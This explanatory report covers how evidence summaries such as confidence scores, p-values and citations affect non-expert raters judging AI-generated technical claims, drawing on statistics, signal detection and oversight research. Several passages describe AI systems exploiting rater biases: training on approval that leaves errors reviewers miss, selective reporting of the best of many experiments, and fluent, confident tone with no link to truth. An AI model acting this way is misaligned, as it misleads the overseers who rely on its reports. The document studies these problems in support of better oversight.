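# What evidence summaries help non-expert evaluators judge AI-generated technical claims

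## The rating task and the information that can accompany a claim

A non-expert evaluator, or rater, is a person who judges claims in a field they have no training in. AI developers rely on raters to assess the answers, arguments and research results that their systems produce, and use the ratings to train and check those systems. An evidence summary is a short piece of information shown beside a claim to help the rater judge it, such as a confidence score, a source label, a p-value or a quoted passage. Some evidence summaries make raters more accurate, while others only make them more inclined to agree with what they read, and a careless study can confuse the two effects. Relevant research comes from psychology, statistics and work on human oversight of AI, but few experiments test untrained people judging technical claims made by an AI.

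### How ratings train and check AI systems

In a common form of training, a language model produces two answers to one request and a rater picks the better one. Engineers then train a second model to predict raters' choices, and adjust the language model until its answers score well on those predictions. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training will therefore push the language model towards confident wrong answers, including on requests that no rater read.

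Human judgement enters at other points too. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, traces its role in curating training data, learning preferences, auditing AI systems and overseeing them at work. The paper, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, names five bottlenecks in human supervision: people's judgements are biased and shift with context, people disagree about values, they have limited attention, they reason poorly about what would have happened otherwise, and they cannot verify what lies beyond their expertise. Evidence summaries are mainly a response to the lack of expertise, but they can also trigger biases. A number beside a claim, for example, may cause anchoring, in which a figure seen first influences a judgement more than its value as evidence justifies. *The Cognitive Science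 of AI Alignment*, a workshop paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and a partly different group of colleagues, lists anchoring among the distortions that contaminate human feedback. It adds that researchers have rarely applied the large literature on such distortions to the rating of open-ended text.

AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda describes the problem in a form that experimenters can use. A model produces text, code or actions whose true quality could in principle be established, even if nobody can see it at a glance. The model knows more about the task than the raters do, and more than any AI systems that may help them. The raters' judgements then shape the model. The agenda's example is a judge who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. Scalable oversight is the general problem of rewarding the right behaviour in an AI system when people cannot efficiently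 judge that behaviour. Most proposals try to reduce a hard judgement to an easier one, for instance by giving the rater an AI assistant or by having two strong models argue opposite sides.

Whether someone is an expert depends on the claim being judged. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, observe that even the best experts know only one narrow area, so a cardiologist is a non-expert when the claim concerns compilers. As AI systems take on work that spans many fields, nearly everyone who supervises them will be a non-expert much of the time.

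Assuming that the truth is knowable makes experiments easier, since an experimenter can take claims with established answers, hide the answers and count how often raters get them right. Real claims often have no established answer. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) separate crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, from fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree about whether the work is good. They focus on fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue, without experimental evidence, that human approval does not indicate correctness on these tasks, and that training on approval leaves a model with the kind of errors reviewers are least likely to catch, because it removes only the errors that raters notice and penalise.

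That argument bears on an open problem in the AISI agenda. The agenda states that lay people can judge how far to trust an expert's message by surface features such as its tone, confidence or crispness, and asks whether AI output on specialist subjects carries similar signals. The agenda cites no study for its premise about human experts, and extending it to models is a large step. People who do not know a subject often struggle to sound as though they do, but a language model can write fluently whether or not it has the facts right. Training will also give the model a crisp tone if raters reward one.

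An evidence summary is meant to give the rater a better basis for judgment than tone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer searches for cues that something is wrong. A cue is any single feature that a rater can use as a sign that a claim is true or false, and cue validity is how strongly that feature correlates with the truth of the claims it accompanies. The framework's first precondition is that the overseer can notice the cue, which a poor interface or lack of time may prevent.

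### A claim and its cues

Suppose an AI system has tested a method for improving another program. In each of 100 runs it scored the program with and without the method and recorded the difference. Its report to the rater reads:

> The method raises the test score by 2 points on average over 100 runs (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.8; p = 0.03). Model confidence: 85%. Sources: two citations.

The rater has to decide whether to accept that the method works, and three kinds of cue are on offer.

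The 85% is an uncertainty estimate called model confidence, the probability the system gives that its own answer is correct. It deserves weight only if the system's past probabilities have matched how often it was right. The two citations are a cue to source quality, and their value depends on whether the cited works exist, are reliable, and support the sentence they follow. The average, the interval and the p-value express statistical strength, meaning how strongly the study's data support the finding.

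Anyone who has the hundred differences can recompute the confidence interval from them, but not the 85% confidence figure, although both express uncertainty. The cues can also fail separately. For example, the arithmetic may be sound even if the citations are irrelevant, and the confidence figure may be little more than habitual wording even if the citations are excellent.

### What the statistics mean

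The hundred differences vary around their average of 2 points. The standard deviation measures outcome variability, or how widely individual results scatter around their average. Calculated from the interval, it is about 9.2 points. The standard error measures inferential uncertainty, or how much the average would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment many times. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so 9.2 / √100 = 0.92. With 400 runs the standard error would fall to 0.46, but the standard deviation would stay near 9.2, because more data make the estimate of the average more precise without making individual runs more alike.

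A reader can easily mistake the interval for an average for the spread of individual results. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, imagines a sample of 36 people with an average blood sugar of 106 mg/dL, a standard deviation of 30 and hence a standard error of 5. About 95% of the individuals fall between 46 and 166, while the interval for the average runs only from 96 to 116. He complains that many authors report the standard error to make their data look less variable. The interval in the AI's report, "0.2 to 3.8", similarly makes the results look less variable. If the differences follow a bell curve, the method lowered the score in about 41 of the 100 runs, which would be hard to tell from the interval.

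A 95% confidence interval is a range that an analyst computes from the data, here the estimate plus or minus about 1.96 standard errors, or 2 ± 1.8. The 95% describes the procedure, in that if analysts computed such intervals in many studies and all their assumptions held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. It is not the probability that this interval contains the true gain, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) emphasize in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. To calculate that probability, an analyst must add assumptions about which gains were plausible beforehand. Confusing the two is common, according to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, and the mistake appears even in guides to the subject. Pugliese, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Veterinarians’ brief guide to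 confidence intervals, standardized effect size*, give the long-run definition but then, discussing a study of racehorses, write of 95% certainty that the true difference lies inside the interval.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the method had no effect and every other assumption of the analysis were correct. With p = 0.03, a method with no effect would produce an average difference of at least 2 points, up or down, in about 3% of such experiments, but this does not mean there is a 3% chance that the method has no effect.

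Among the "other assumptions", Greenland and colleagues include one that readers seldom consider, that nobody chose to present this result because its p-value was small. This assumption needs particular attention when an AI system can easily run many experiments. If the system had tried twenty useless methods in independent experiments and reported only the best, it would have had about a 46% chance of finding at least one with p at or below 0.03. The rater in the example would see exactly the same report, because it doesn't state how many methods the system tried. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, which gives the American Statistical Association's position, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) therefore ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored and which analyses they ran.

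Effect size is the magnitude of the difference, here 2 points in raw terms. A standardised effect size expresses the difference in standard deviations so that results on different scales can be compared. The best-known version, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two group averages by their pooled standard deviation; for paired differences like these, the corresponding ratio is 2 / 9.2, or about 0.22. Jacob Cohen suggested 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, but cautioned against applying these labels mindlessly. Whether 2 points matter depends on the test, which an untrained rater does not know, and the p-value does not help. Pugliese and colleagues imagine a trial with 2,500 cats in each group, in which a new painkiller beats the old one with p = 0.04 but by only one point on a 20-point scale, so a vet might reasonably not switch.

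The Bayes factor compares two hypotheses. It is the number of times more probable the data are if the method has an effect than if it has none. As Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, explain, a reader who starts with some odds that the method works should multiply them by the Bayes factor:

odds after the data = odds before the data × Bayes factor

They also give an upper limit that requires only the p-value. Under reasonable assumptions, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect is at most 1 / (−e × p × ln p), where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 0.03 the limit is 3.5. If the method works, then, the data are at most 3.5 times as probable as they would be if it did nothing, which is much weaker evidence than "3%" suggests.

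The actual figure may be lower still. Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, revive an approximation from the 1930s. For p below 0.10, the Bayes factor in favour of *no* effect is roughly 3 × p × √n, where n is the sample size. With 100 runs that comes to 0.9, so the data hardly favour either side. With 10,000 runs and the same p-value it would be 9 to 1 in favour of no effect, because the average gain would then be only about 0.2 points. A hypothesis that allows for effects of ordinary size predicts a result so close to zero less well than the hypothesis of no effect does. Aust and colleagues compared the underlying formula with standard Bayes factors for 704 published t-tests, and it was off by more than a factor of three only in very small samples.

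These figures depend on a default assumption about how large real effects tend to be, which a statistician may reject. Greenland and colleagues note that many statisticians do not accept Bayes factors as the standard for judging p-values. Still, the American Statistical Association's statement describes a p-value near 0.05, taken by itself, as only weak evidence against the hypothesis of no effect. Its drafters debated that wording at some length.

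### Why 85% and 95% are not comparable

In the AI's report, the 95% is how often a method of computing intervals succeeds over many studies, while the 85% is the probability the system assigns to its own answer being right. Checking the 95% would require many intervals from valid studies. To check the 85%, one would collect many claims that the system had rated at about 85% and count how many were true. Neither percentage can be derived from the other, and their average has no meaning.

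The Bayes factor gives an idea of the gap between them. A reader who began with even odds that the method works could reach at most 78% from these data with the ceiling of 3.5, and only about 53% with the approximation from Aust and colleagues. If one in five methods of this sort works, the maximum falls to 47%. To reach 85%, the system must have started with odds of at least 1.6 to 1 in favour of the method. The cited papers may justify those odds, or the system may be overconfident, and the rater cannot tell which from the report.

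The system's 85% confidence is also ambiguous. It could apply to the claim that the method helps at all, that it helps by about 2 points, that it would help on a different test, or only that the report states the results correctly. A rater can accept the last claim and still doubt the others.

### Measuring whether a summary helps

The simplest measure of success is accuracy, the share of claims that raters judge correctly. It mixes two things that researchers need to keep apart. Discrimination is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Response bias is a general tendency to accept or to reject. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed for the study of perception, gives a formula for each. A hit is a true claim that the rater accepts, and a false alarm is a false claim that the rater accepts. With H as the proportion of true claims accepted and FA as the proportion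 of false claims accepted,

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0. A d′ of zero means that the rater is guessing, and a higher d′ means better discrimination. A negative c indicates a bias towards accepting claims, and a positive c a bias towards rejecting them. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, used both measures on 634 people, nearly all of them students in Chile, who judged true and false headlines about COVID-19. Participants with more pseudoscientific beliefs had lower discrimination, while their response bias differed little. Headlines are not technical claims and no AI was involved, but the formulas apply to raters of AI output without any change.

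Suppose now that raters judge 100 claims from an AI system, 50 true and 50 false, under three conditions. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 70% | 1.09 | +0.29 |
| Persuasive summary | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Informative summary | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |

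The persuasive and informative summaries both raise acceptance of true claims from 60% to 80%, so an experimenter who tested only true claims would report the same large benefit for both. But the persuasive summary leaves discrimination unchanged, because raters accept ten more false claims as well as ten more true ones. They might well also report more trust in the system if asked in a questionnaire, but the increase would not show whether their verdicts had improved.

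Accuracy also depends on the mix of true and false claims. If 80 of the 100 claims were true, the same persuasive summary would raise accuracy from 64% to 76%. If only 20 were true, it would lower accuracy from 76% to 64%. The raters' ability to tell true claims from false ones is the same in both cases, so a study that reports only accuracy, on a set of mostly true claims, may be measuring only how readily raters agree.

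When raters or systems give probabilities instead of verdicts, researchers also measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. Of the claims that a well-calibrated system rates at 85%, about 85% are true. A well-calibrated system can still be poor at discrimination, which is telling true claims from false ones. For example, a system that gave each of the 100 claims in the table a 50% probability would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish between them at all.

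Studies of AI assistance describe raters' errors as over-reliance or under-reliance. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, so that the rater errs more often than they would alone. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring the AI when it is right. In the table, the persuasive summary reduces under-reliance, because raters wrongly reject 10 true claims instead of 20, but it increases over-reliance, because they accept ten more false claims. AISI lists as an open problem whether raters rely on AI assistance too little or too much, given how accurate the assistant is. The answer may depend on what the assistant displays. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the facts in AI output. They found that showing the AI's explanation, confidence and labels led to over-reliance, while showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate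 trust.

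## Theory: when a cue can improve a judgement and when it must harm it

A cue can change a rational belief only through its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the cue if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The Bayes factor in the previous section is a likelihood ratio for a whole set of data. A rational evaluator can use a label beside a claim in the same way, by multiplying the prior odds that the claim is true by the label's likelihood ratio.

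### A worked example

Suppose 60% of an AI system's claims are true, and the system puts a "high confidence" mark on 80% of its true claims and 40% of its false ones. Out of 100 claims, the mark appears on 48 of the 60 true claims and 16 of the 40 false ones. A rater who accepts every claim is right 60 times. A rater who accepts only marked claims is right 72 times, on the 48 marked true claims and the 24 unmarked false ones.

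The mark's likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, so it doubles the odds that a claim is true from 1.5 to 3, a probability of 75%. A missing mark has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.6, or one third, and lowers the odds to 0.5, a probability of 33%. The gain of 12 points comes entirely from the 36 unmarked claims, because the rater's decision changes only on those.

If, after retraining, false claims also carry the mark 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the mark no longer helps a rater tell true claims from false ones. A rater who still accepts only marked claims gets 48 + 8 = 56 right, which is worse than ignoring the mark, because the rule rejects twelve true claims and only eight false ones.

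The rule starts to do harm while the mark still helps distinguish true claims from false ones. If *f* is the share of false claims that carry the mark, the rule's accuracy in percent is 88 − 40*f*, which drops below 60 once *f* passes 70%. At 75%, the mark is still slightly more common on true claims, but the rule is right only 58% of the time.

| True claims in the batch | Mark on true / false claims | Accept everything | Accept only marked claims |
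|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% / 40% | 60% | 72% |
| 60% | 80% / 75% | 60% | 58% |
| 60% | 80% / 80% | 60% | 56% |
| 80% | 80% / 40% | 80% | 76% |

The mark in the last row is as informative as the one in the first, but more of the claims are true. Even an unmarked claim has a 57% chance of being true, so the rater should accept claims with or without the mark. A mark of this quality can improve accuracy only if between a third and three quarters of the claims are true. Whether a mark can help also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If accepting a false claim is four times as bad as rejecting a true one, a rater should be 80% sure before accepting. The original mark would then not change the rater's decisions, because even a marked claim has only a 75% chance of being true.

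Cues that are each too weak to settle a judgement may settle it together. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI system that each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83% if the doctor and the system err independently.

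### Validity and weight

The psychologist Egon Brunswik described judgement in the 1950s as looking at something hidden through a lens made of visible cues. A full account needs both sides of the lens, as the Brunswik Society (2025) explains in its primer: the task on one side, and the person's judgement on the other. Each cue has its validity on the task side and a weight on the person's side, which is how strongly it influences the judgement. Researchers commonly fit a regression to each half, according to the *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023). For the person's side, *Whose Alignment?* (2026) gives the equation as

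J = β₀ + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + …

where J is the judgement, each C is a cue and each β is the weight the person gives it. Nothing forces these weights to match the validities. *Whose Alignment?* cites a 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth in which people systematically gave cues the wrong weights, and another study in which practitioners weighted cues differently from their organisation's guidelines. Telling raters to look at the sources may therefore not make them do so.

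Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond took the model into the study of clinical judgement and introduced the "lens model equation", as Dhami and Mumpower (2018) recount in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*. Leaving out a term for knowledge that the listed cues do not capture, it reads

achievement = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Achievement is the correlation between a person's judgements and the truth. Rₑ is how well the cues predict the truth when weighted correctly, Rₛ is how consistently the person applies their own weights, and G is how closely the predictions from the two sets of weights agree. If Rₑ is 0.6 and Rₛ is 0.8, a person with perfect weights (G = 1) achieves 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and a person with a G of 0.5 achieves 0.24. Adding a valid cue to an evidence summary raises Rₑ, but it improves a person's judgements only if falls in G and Rₛ do not outweigh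 that gain.

Measuring a cue's validity requires an independent record of the truth. Science News' *A Maverick Reclaimed* describes a study in which Hammond asked 21 highway engineers to judge the safety of 40 highways from videotapes. He used accident statistics to score their judgements and to find the most informative features of the highways. Forecasting studies, covered in a later section, do something similar for the cues in research papers.

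### How a valid cue can mislead

**Overweighting.** A rater usually knows that high confidence counts in a claim's favour, but not by how much. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that people who are unsure how strong evidence is adjust their estimates by a moderate amount, which is too much for weak evidence and too little for strong evidence. They showed 500 people a single card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked how likely the card was to have come from each deck. When the more common suit made up less than three fifths of the deck, participants moved their estimates too far, and they treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. When it made up two thirds or more, they moved their estimates too little. Another 500 people, all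 basketball fans, overreacted to baskets early in a game and underreacted to baskets near the end.

This error alone can turn a weak but valid mark into a harmful one. When 75% of false claims carry the mark, a missing mark has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 and lowers the odds that a claim is true from 1.5 to 1.2, so the rater should still accept it. A rater who doubles the strength of that evidence squares the ratio to 0.64, which lowers the odds to 0.96. The rater then rejects the claim, and accuracy drops from 60% to 58%. However, the theory assumes that people notice the evidence, and a rater could easily overlook a missing mark.

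**Counting correlated cues twice.** Suppose a model writes crisply exactly when it prints the mark. Tone and mark together still have a likelihood ratio of 2, but a rater who treats them as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 4 and puts the probability that a claim is true at 86% instead of 75%. In the batch where 80% of claims are true, counting a missing mark once leaves the odds at 1.33 and the rater accepts the claim, but counting it twice lowers the odds to 0.44 and the rater rejects it, which reduces accuracy from 80% to 76%.

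Amin and colleagues prove that, under common measures of error, the benefit of showing a person an AI signal equals the value of the new information in it minus a penalty for misusing it. An ideal user pays no penalty, so extra information never makes an ideal user worse. To see when other people do get worse, they model a person and an AI system who each average some noisy clues about an unknown quantity. The person treats the two averages as independent although they share clues. Let λ be the share of the system's clues that the person already has. If λ is below one half, the system always helps. Above that, it helps only if its precision (the inverse of its error variance) exceeds

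(τ₀ + τ_H) × (2λ − 1)

where τ₀ is the precision of the person's starting belief and τ_H that of the person's own clues. With both equal to 1 and λ at 0.67, the threshold is 0.68, and any less precise system makes the person's estimates worse.

An untrained rater and the AI probably have few clues in common about a technical claim, so this exact situation may be rare. Overlap is more likely within the evidence summary, since the AI's confidence, tone and explanation all come from the same model. The theory also makes the optimistic assumption that raters know how precise each signal is.

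**Anchoring.** Anchoring differs from ordinary overweighting in that order matters: a figure has more pull if the rater sees it before forming a view. Some pull is desirable when the figure is informative. Suppose that the rater's own estimate and the displayed figure have independent errors, averaging zero, with mean squares *a* and *b*. If the rater ends up giving the figure a weight *w*, the mean squared error is

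(1 − w)² × a + w² × b

The best weight to put on the figure is a / (a + b), where a is the rater's squared error and b is the figure's. Using the figure improves the rater's estimate as long as its weight is less than twice the best weight. If the figure's squared error is three times the rater's, for example, the best weight is a quarter, and anchoring does harm once the weight passes one half. Non-experts often have poor estimates of their own, so they should give a good figure a lot of weight. They should give an uninformative figure almost none, and any strong pull towards it is harmful.

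One possible remedy is to have raters commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses an experiment by Fogliato's team in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's recommendation together with the question, while others made a prediction first and revised it after seeing the recommendation. Fogliato's team found no clear difference in accuracy. The reanalysis found that the best attainable scores differed between the two conditions, so similar accuracy need not mean that both groups used their information equally well. This one experiment isn't enough to establish whether the order of display matters, especially for technical claims.

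**Replacing the rater's own checking.** Suppose a rater who checks claims carefully accepts 85% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. If 60% of claims are true, the rater's accuracy is 83%. If the rater follows the original mark instead of checking, accuracy falls to 72%. The mark also can't help a rater who does check, provided its errors are independent of the rater's. A claim that passes the check but lacks the mark is still more likely to be true than false, with odds of about 2.1 in its favour. A claim that fails the check but has the mark is still more likely to be false, with odds of about 0.56 in its favour. The rater therefore does best to follow the check in both cases.

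The mark helps a rater who has no time to check everything. Someone who can check only a random half of the claims would score 77.5% by following the mark on the rest, and 71.5% by accepting all of the rest. Whether a confidence label helps therefore depends partly on what raters would have done without it. If labels led raters to check less, that could also explain the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found among their fact-checkers.

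### Comparing raters with an ideal user

If raters gain little from a cue, either they used it badly or it contained little useful information. Jessica Hullman of Northwestern University, with Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu and others, distinguishes these cases by calculating what an ideal user of the same information would have scored. This user knows how often each cue accompanies the truth, updates by Bayes's rule and chooses the answer with the best expected payoff. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to charts to tell whether people failed to extract the information or failed to make the best decision with it.

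For AI advice, Guo and colleagues define the baseline as the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the score of an ideal user who chooses between the two case by case. They then calculate what this ideal user would score if, when the AI and the person disagreed, the user had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did. The gap between the benchmark and this restricted score is *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the restricted score and the participants' actual score is *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. They express both losses as shares of the distance from baseline to benchmark.

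Similar arithmetic works for the batch of marked claims, where the baseline is 60 and the benchmark is 72. Suppose real raters accept 80 claims and get 62 right. An ideal user who had to accept 80 would accept the 64 marked claims and 16 others, and get about 67 right. The raters therefore lost about 5 points by accepting too many claims and another 5 by accepting the wrong ones.

The distinction changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment by Bansal's team, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The original paper suggested that explanations had not helped because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have achieved little.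 In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little from combining the participants' judgements with the AI's.

The method can also measure the value of a single cue. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define a cue's added value as the ideal user's score given the cue and people's decisions, minus the score given the decisions alone. A cue that people already use fully adds nothing. In data from 5,524 people judging whether videos were deepfakes, the AI's predictions carried about 65% of the available value and people's unaided decisions about 15%. The decisions people made after seeing the AI's predictions carried about 30%, so more than half of the value in those predictions was lost.

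The same paper tests whether added value predicts real benefit. In an experiment, 421 people estimated house prices with one of two equally accurate AI models. One model used two features whose meaning the researchers had hidden from participants, so it could add more to what they knew. Participants' errors fell by 6.2 percentage points with this model and 6.0 with the other, a very small difference. When the display also highlighted where the model had information that people lacked, the reduction rose to 6.9 points, compared with 5.9 with an ordinary explanation. The researchers built this knowledge gap into the task and describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

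In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove that an explanation computed only from a model's input and its prediction adds nothing for an ideal user who already has both. Any benefit must come from helping imperfect users make better use of the information they already have. Their reanalysis of the hotel-review data suggests that this help can be indirect, since heatmaps of the words that mattered to the AI raised accuracy by 10 points and heatmaps of random words raised it by 7. They also dispute Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only if people can use them to verify the AI's answer. A note that the AI is often wrong doesn't verify any answer, but it can prompt people to rely on their own knowledge. The theorem does not cover a passage retrieved from a source the rater has never seen, because that passage is new information.

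The benchmark's ideal user knows how often each cue accompanies the truth. Real raters are seldom told this, so part of their shortfall comes from missing information that a line of text might supply. With free text, every claim is also different, so a naive calculation lets the ideal user memorise the answers and score perfectly. Guo's team therefore group similar cases and test the groupings on held-out data, which gives an approximate benchmark.

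### "Phantom Evidence": when looking convincing is cheap

The 56% case depends on false claims coming to carry the mark as often as true ones. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, argue that generative AI has this effect on persuasiveness in general, because developers train it to be plausible and not directly to be true. Writing T for "the output achieves its claimed target" and C for "the output looks convincing", they measure the evidence in a convincing output by the likelihood ratio

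Λ = Pr(C | T) / Pr(C | not T)

If true outputs nearly always look convincing, only the denominator can change much, and as it rises towards the numerator the evidence vanishes. They define phantom evidence as the amount by which an observer overestimates the logarithm of Λ:

Δ = log(N / k_eff)

N is the number of possible outputs the observer has in mind, so the observer thinks a false output has a one in N chance of looking convincing. The effective number of options, k_eff, is 1 divided by the real probability that the generator produces a convincing output when the target is absent. In the running example, N is a million, k_eff is 50 and true outputs look convincing 90% of the time. The observer therefore assumes a likelihood ratio of 900,000, but the real one is 45, and Δ is 4.3 in base-10 logarithms.

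Selection makes the problem worse. If a research process makes 20 independent attempts and reports the best, the chance of a convincing false result rises from 2% to 33%, and the likelihood ratio falls to 2.7. The full formula is Δ_total = log(N × Pr(C | not T)). When the probabilities are small, this is roughly the sum of three terms: the original log(N / k_eff); a selection term log(m_eff), where m_eff is the effective number of independent attempts; and a leakage term. Leakage means that test answers have entered the training or analysis.

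N is the least secure part of this. The paper has no measurement of what people imagine when they read a fluent answer, and few raters can suppose that only one false answer in a million would sound right. Yet in the running example, the gap between N and k_eff accounts for more than three quarters of the phantom evidence. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that Δ has meaning only relative to a stated baseline, and that there is no unique way to count m_eff. The argument about Λ does not need N, and it gives a useful upper limit, since Λ can never exceed k_eff. If 40% of false claims carry a mark, k_eff is 2.5, so the mark can multiply the odds by at most 2.5.

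Another assumption is that true outputs already look convincing nearly every time, so selection makes only the false ones more convincing. Suppose the system in the worked example writes three independent drafts of each claim and shows one that earns the mark, if any does. False claims then carry the mark 78% of the time and true claims 99%, so the likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.27, and accepting only marked claims scores 68%. If the figure for true claims had stayed at 80%, the ratio would have fallen to 1.02. More drafts bring the score down towards 60%, but never below it. For the rule to do worse than ignoring the mark, something must favour false claims over true ones. The oversight experiments described later bear on whether training on human approval does this. The paper's evidence on this point is indirect. It cites a study in which reviewers took 32% of ChatGPT-written abstracts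 for genuine ones, which concerns who wrote a text rather than whether its claims are true.

The argument also assumes that the judge sees only the output's appearance. A different test can make the output informative again, as the paper illustrates with images that AI systems reconstruct from brain scans. If 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, realism has a likelihood ratio of 1.06. Another test is whether the reconstruction can be used to pick out the image the person saw from 100 candidates. If 90% of genuine reconstructions and 1% of spurious ones pass, the ratio is 90. These percentages are assumed, and the authors acknowledge that they chose the example from their own earlier work.

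Repeating a test is a poor substitute for using a better one. If results from one system have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, then by the paper's formula any number of them is worth at most about ten independent results. Polishing the presentation cannot add information about the target either, for much the same reason that explanations add nothing for an ideal user, but a clearer presentation may help a non-expert notice information they would otherwise miss.

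Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend measuring the denominator directly with a negative control. For an evidence summary, that means running the whole system on claims known to be false and counting how many look convincing. The control has to include every selection step. In the three-draft example, testing single drafts would find the mark on 40% of false claims, but raters would see it on 78%.

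## Questionnaires on what readers take statistics to mean

Unlike the ideal user in the previous section, a rater has to work out what each cue is worth from a few figures. The most direct evidence on how people read such figures comes from questionnaires in which researchers describe a result and ask what follows from it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, published in November 2026, covers 55 questionnaire studies with more than 15,000 participants and reports widespread errors in every group. The reviewers excluded studies of laypeople, so the participants were students, scientists and other professionals.

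### Misreadings of the p-value

Many of the p-value questionnaires descend from one that Michael Oakes gave to 70 academic psychologists in Britain and published in 1986. He described an experiment that compared two groups and found a difference with p = 0.01, then listed six statements to mark true or false. None of the six follows from the result. Haller and Krauss (2002), in *Misinterpretations of Significance*, repeated the exercise at six German universities with 44 psychology students, 39 lecturers and professors who did not teach statistics, and 30 people who did. They added a warning that several or none of the statements might be correct. Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch (2004), in *The Null Ritual*, give the percentage of each group that accepted each statement:

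| Statement about a result with p = 0.01 | Students | Other lecturers | Statistics teachers | Oakes's psychologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No effect" is absolutely disproved | 34 | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| You have found the probability of "no effect" | 32 | 26 | 17 | 36 |
| The effect is absolutely proved | 20 | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| You can deduce the probability of an effect | 59 | 33 | 33 | 66 |
| You know the probability that rejecting "no effect" is a mistake | 68 | 67 | 73 | 86 |
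| Repeats would be significant 99% of the time | 41 | 49 | 37 | 60 |

Every student accepted at least one statement, as did 80% of the statistics teachers. Oakes's scenario contained a mistake in its degrees of freedom, a number that depends on sample size. A Chinese survey of 346 psychology students and researchers corrected the mistake and found similar error rates, according to The Research's *hypothesis testing and confidence interval Misinterpretations among Psychology researchers and students*, an online review of 32 studies.

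Relatively few people mistook a small p-value for proof, but far more took it for the probability that the finding is false, and how many did so depended on the wording. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that the fifth statement makes the same claim as the second, because rejecting "no effect" is a mistake only if there is no effect. Yet 73% of the statistics teachers accepted the fifth and only 17% accepted the second. Many teachers probably recognised the phrase "wrong decision" from the textbook definition of the 5% error rate, which applies only when there really is no effect.

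### How often a significant finding is false

In the running example, the AI system reports a gain of 2 points with p = 0.03, which is commonly misread as a 3% chance that the method does nothing. The real chance depends on what share of such claims are true to begin with. Suppose that a system makes 1,000 claims, that 100 are true, and that each test has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect (its power). At the usual 5% threshold, 80 of the true claims and 45 of the 900 false ones will be significant, so 36% of the 125 significant claims are false.

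| Claims true at the start | Power | True and significant | False and significant | Significant claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 80% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 50% | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 80% | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 80% | 8 | about 50 | 14% |

A power of 50% is realistic. Gigerenzer and colleagues note that in 1962 Jacob Cohen found an average power of about 50% for medium-sized effects in a major psychology journal. They also give an extreme example of a low starting rate. If one person in 10,000 has HIV, and a test detects nearly every infection but wrongly flags one in 10,000 healthy people, then a positive result has a p-value of 0.0001 but only a 50% chance of being correct.

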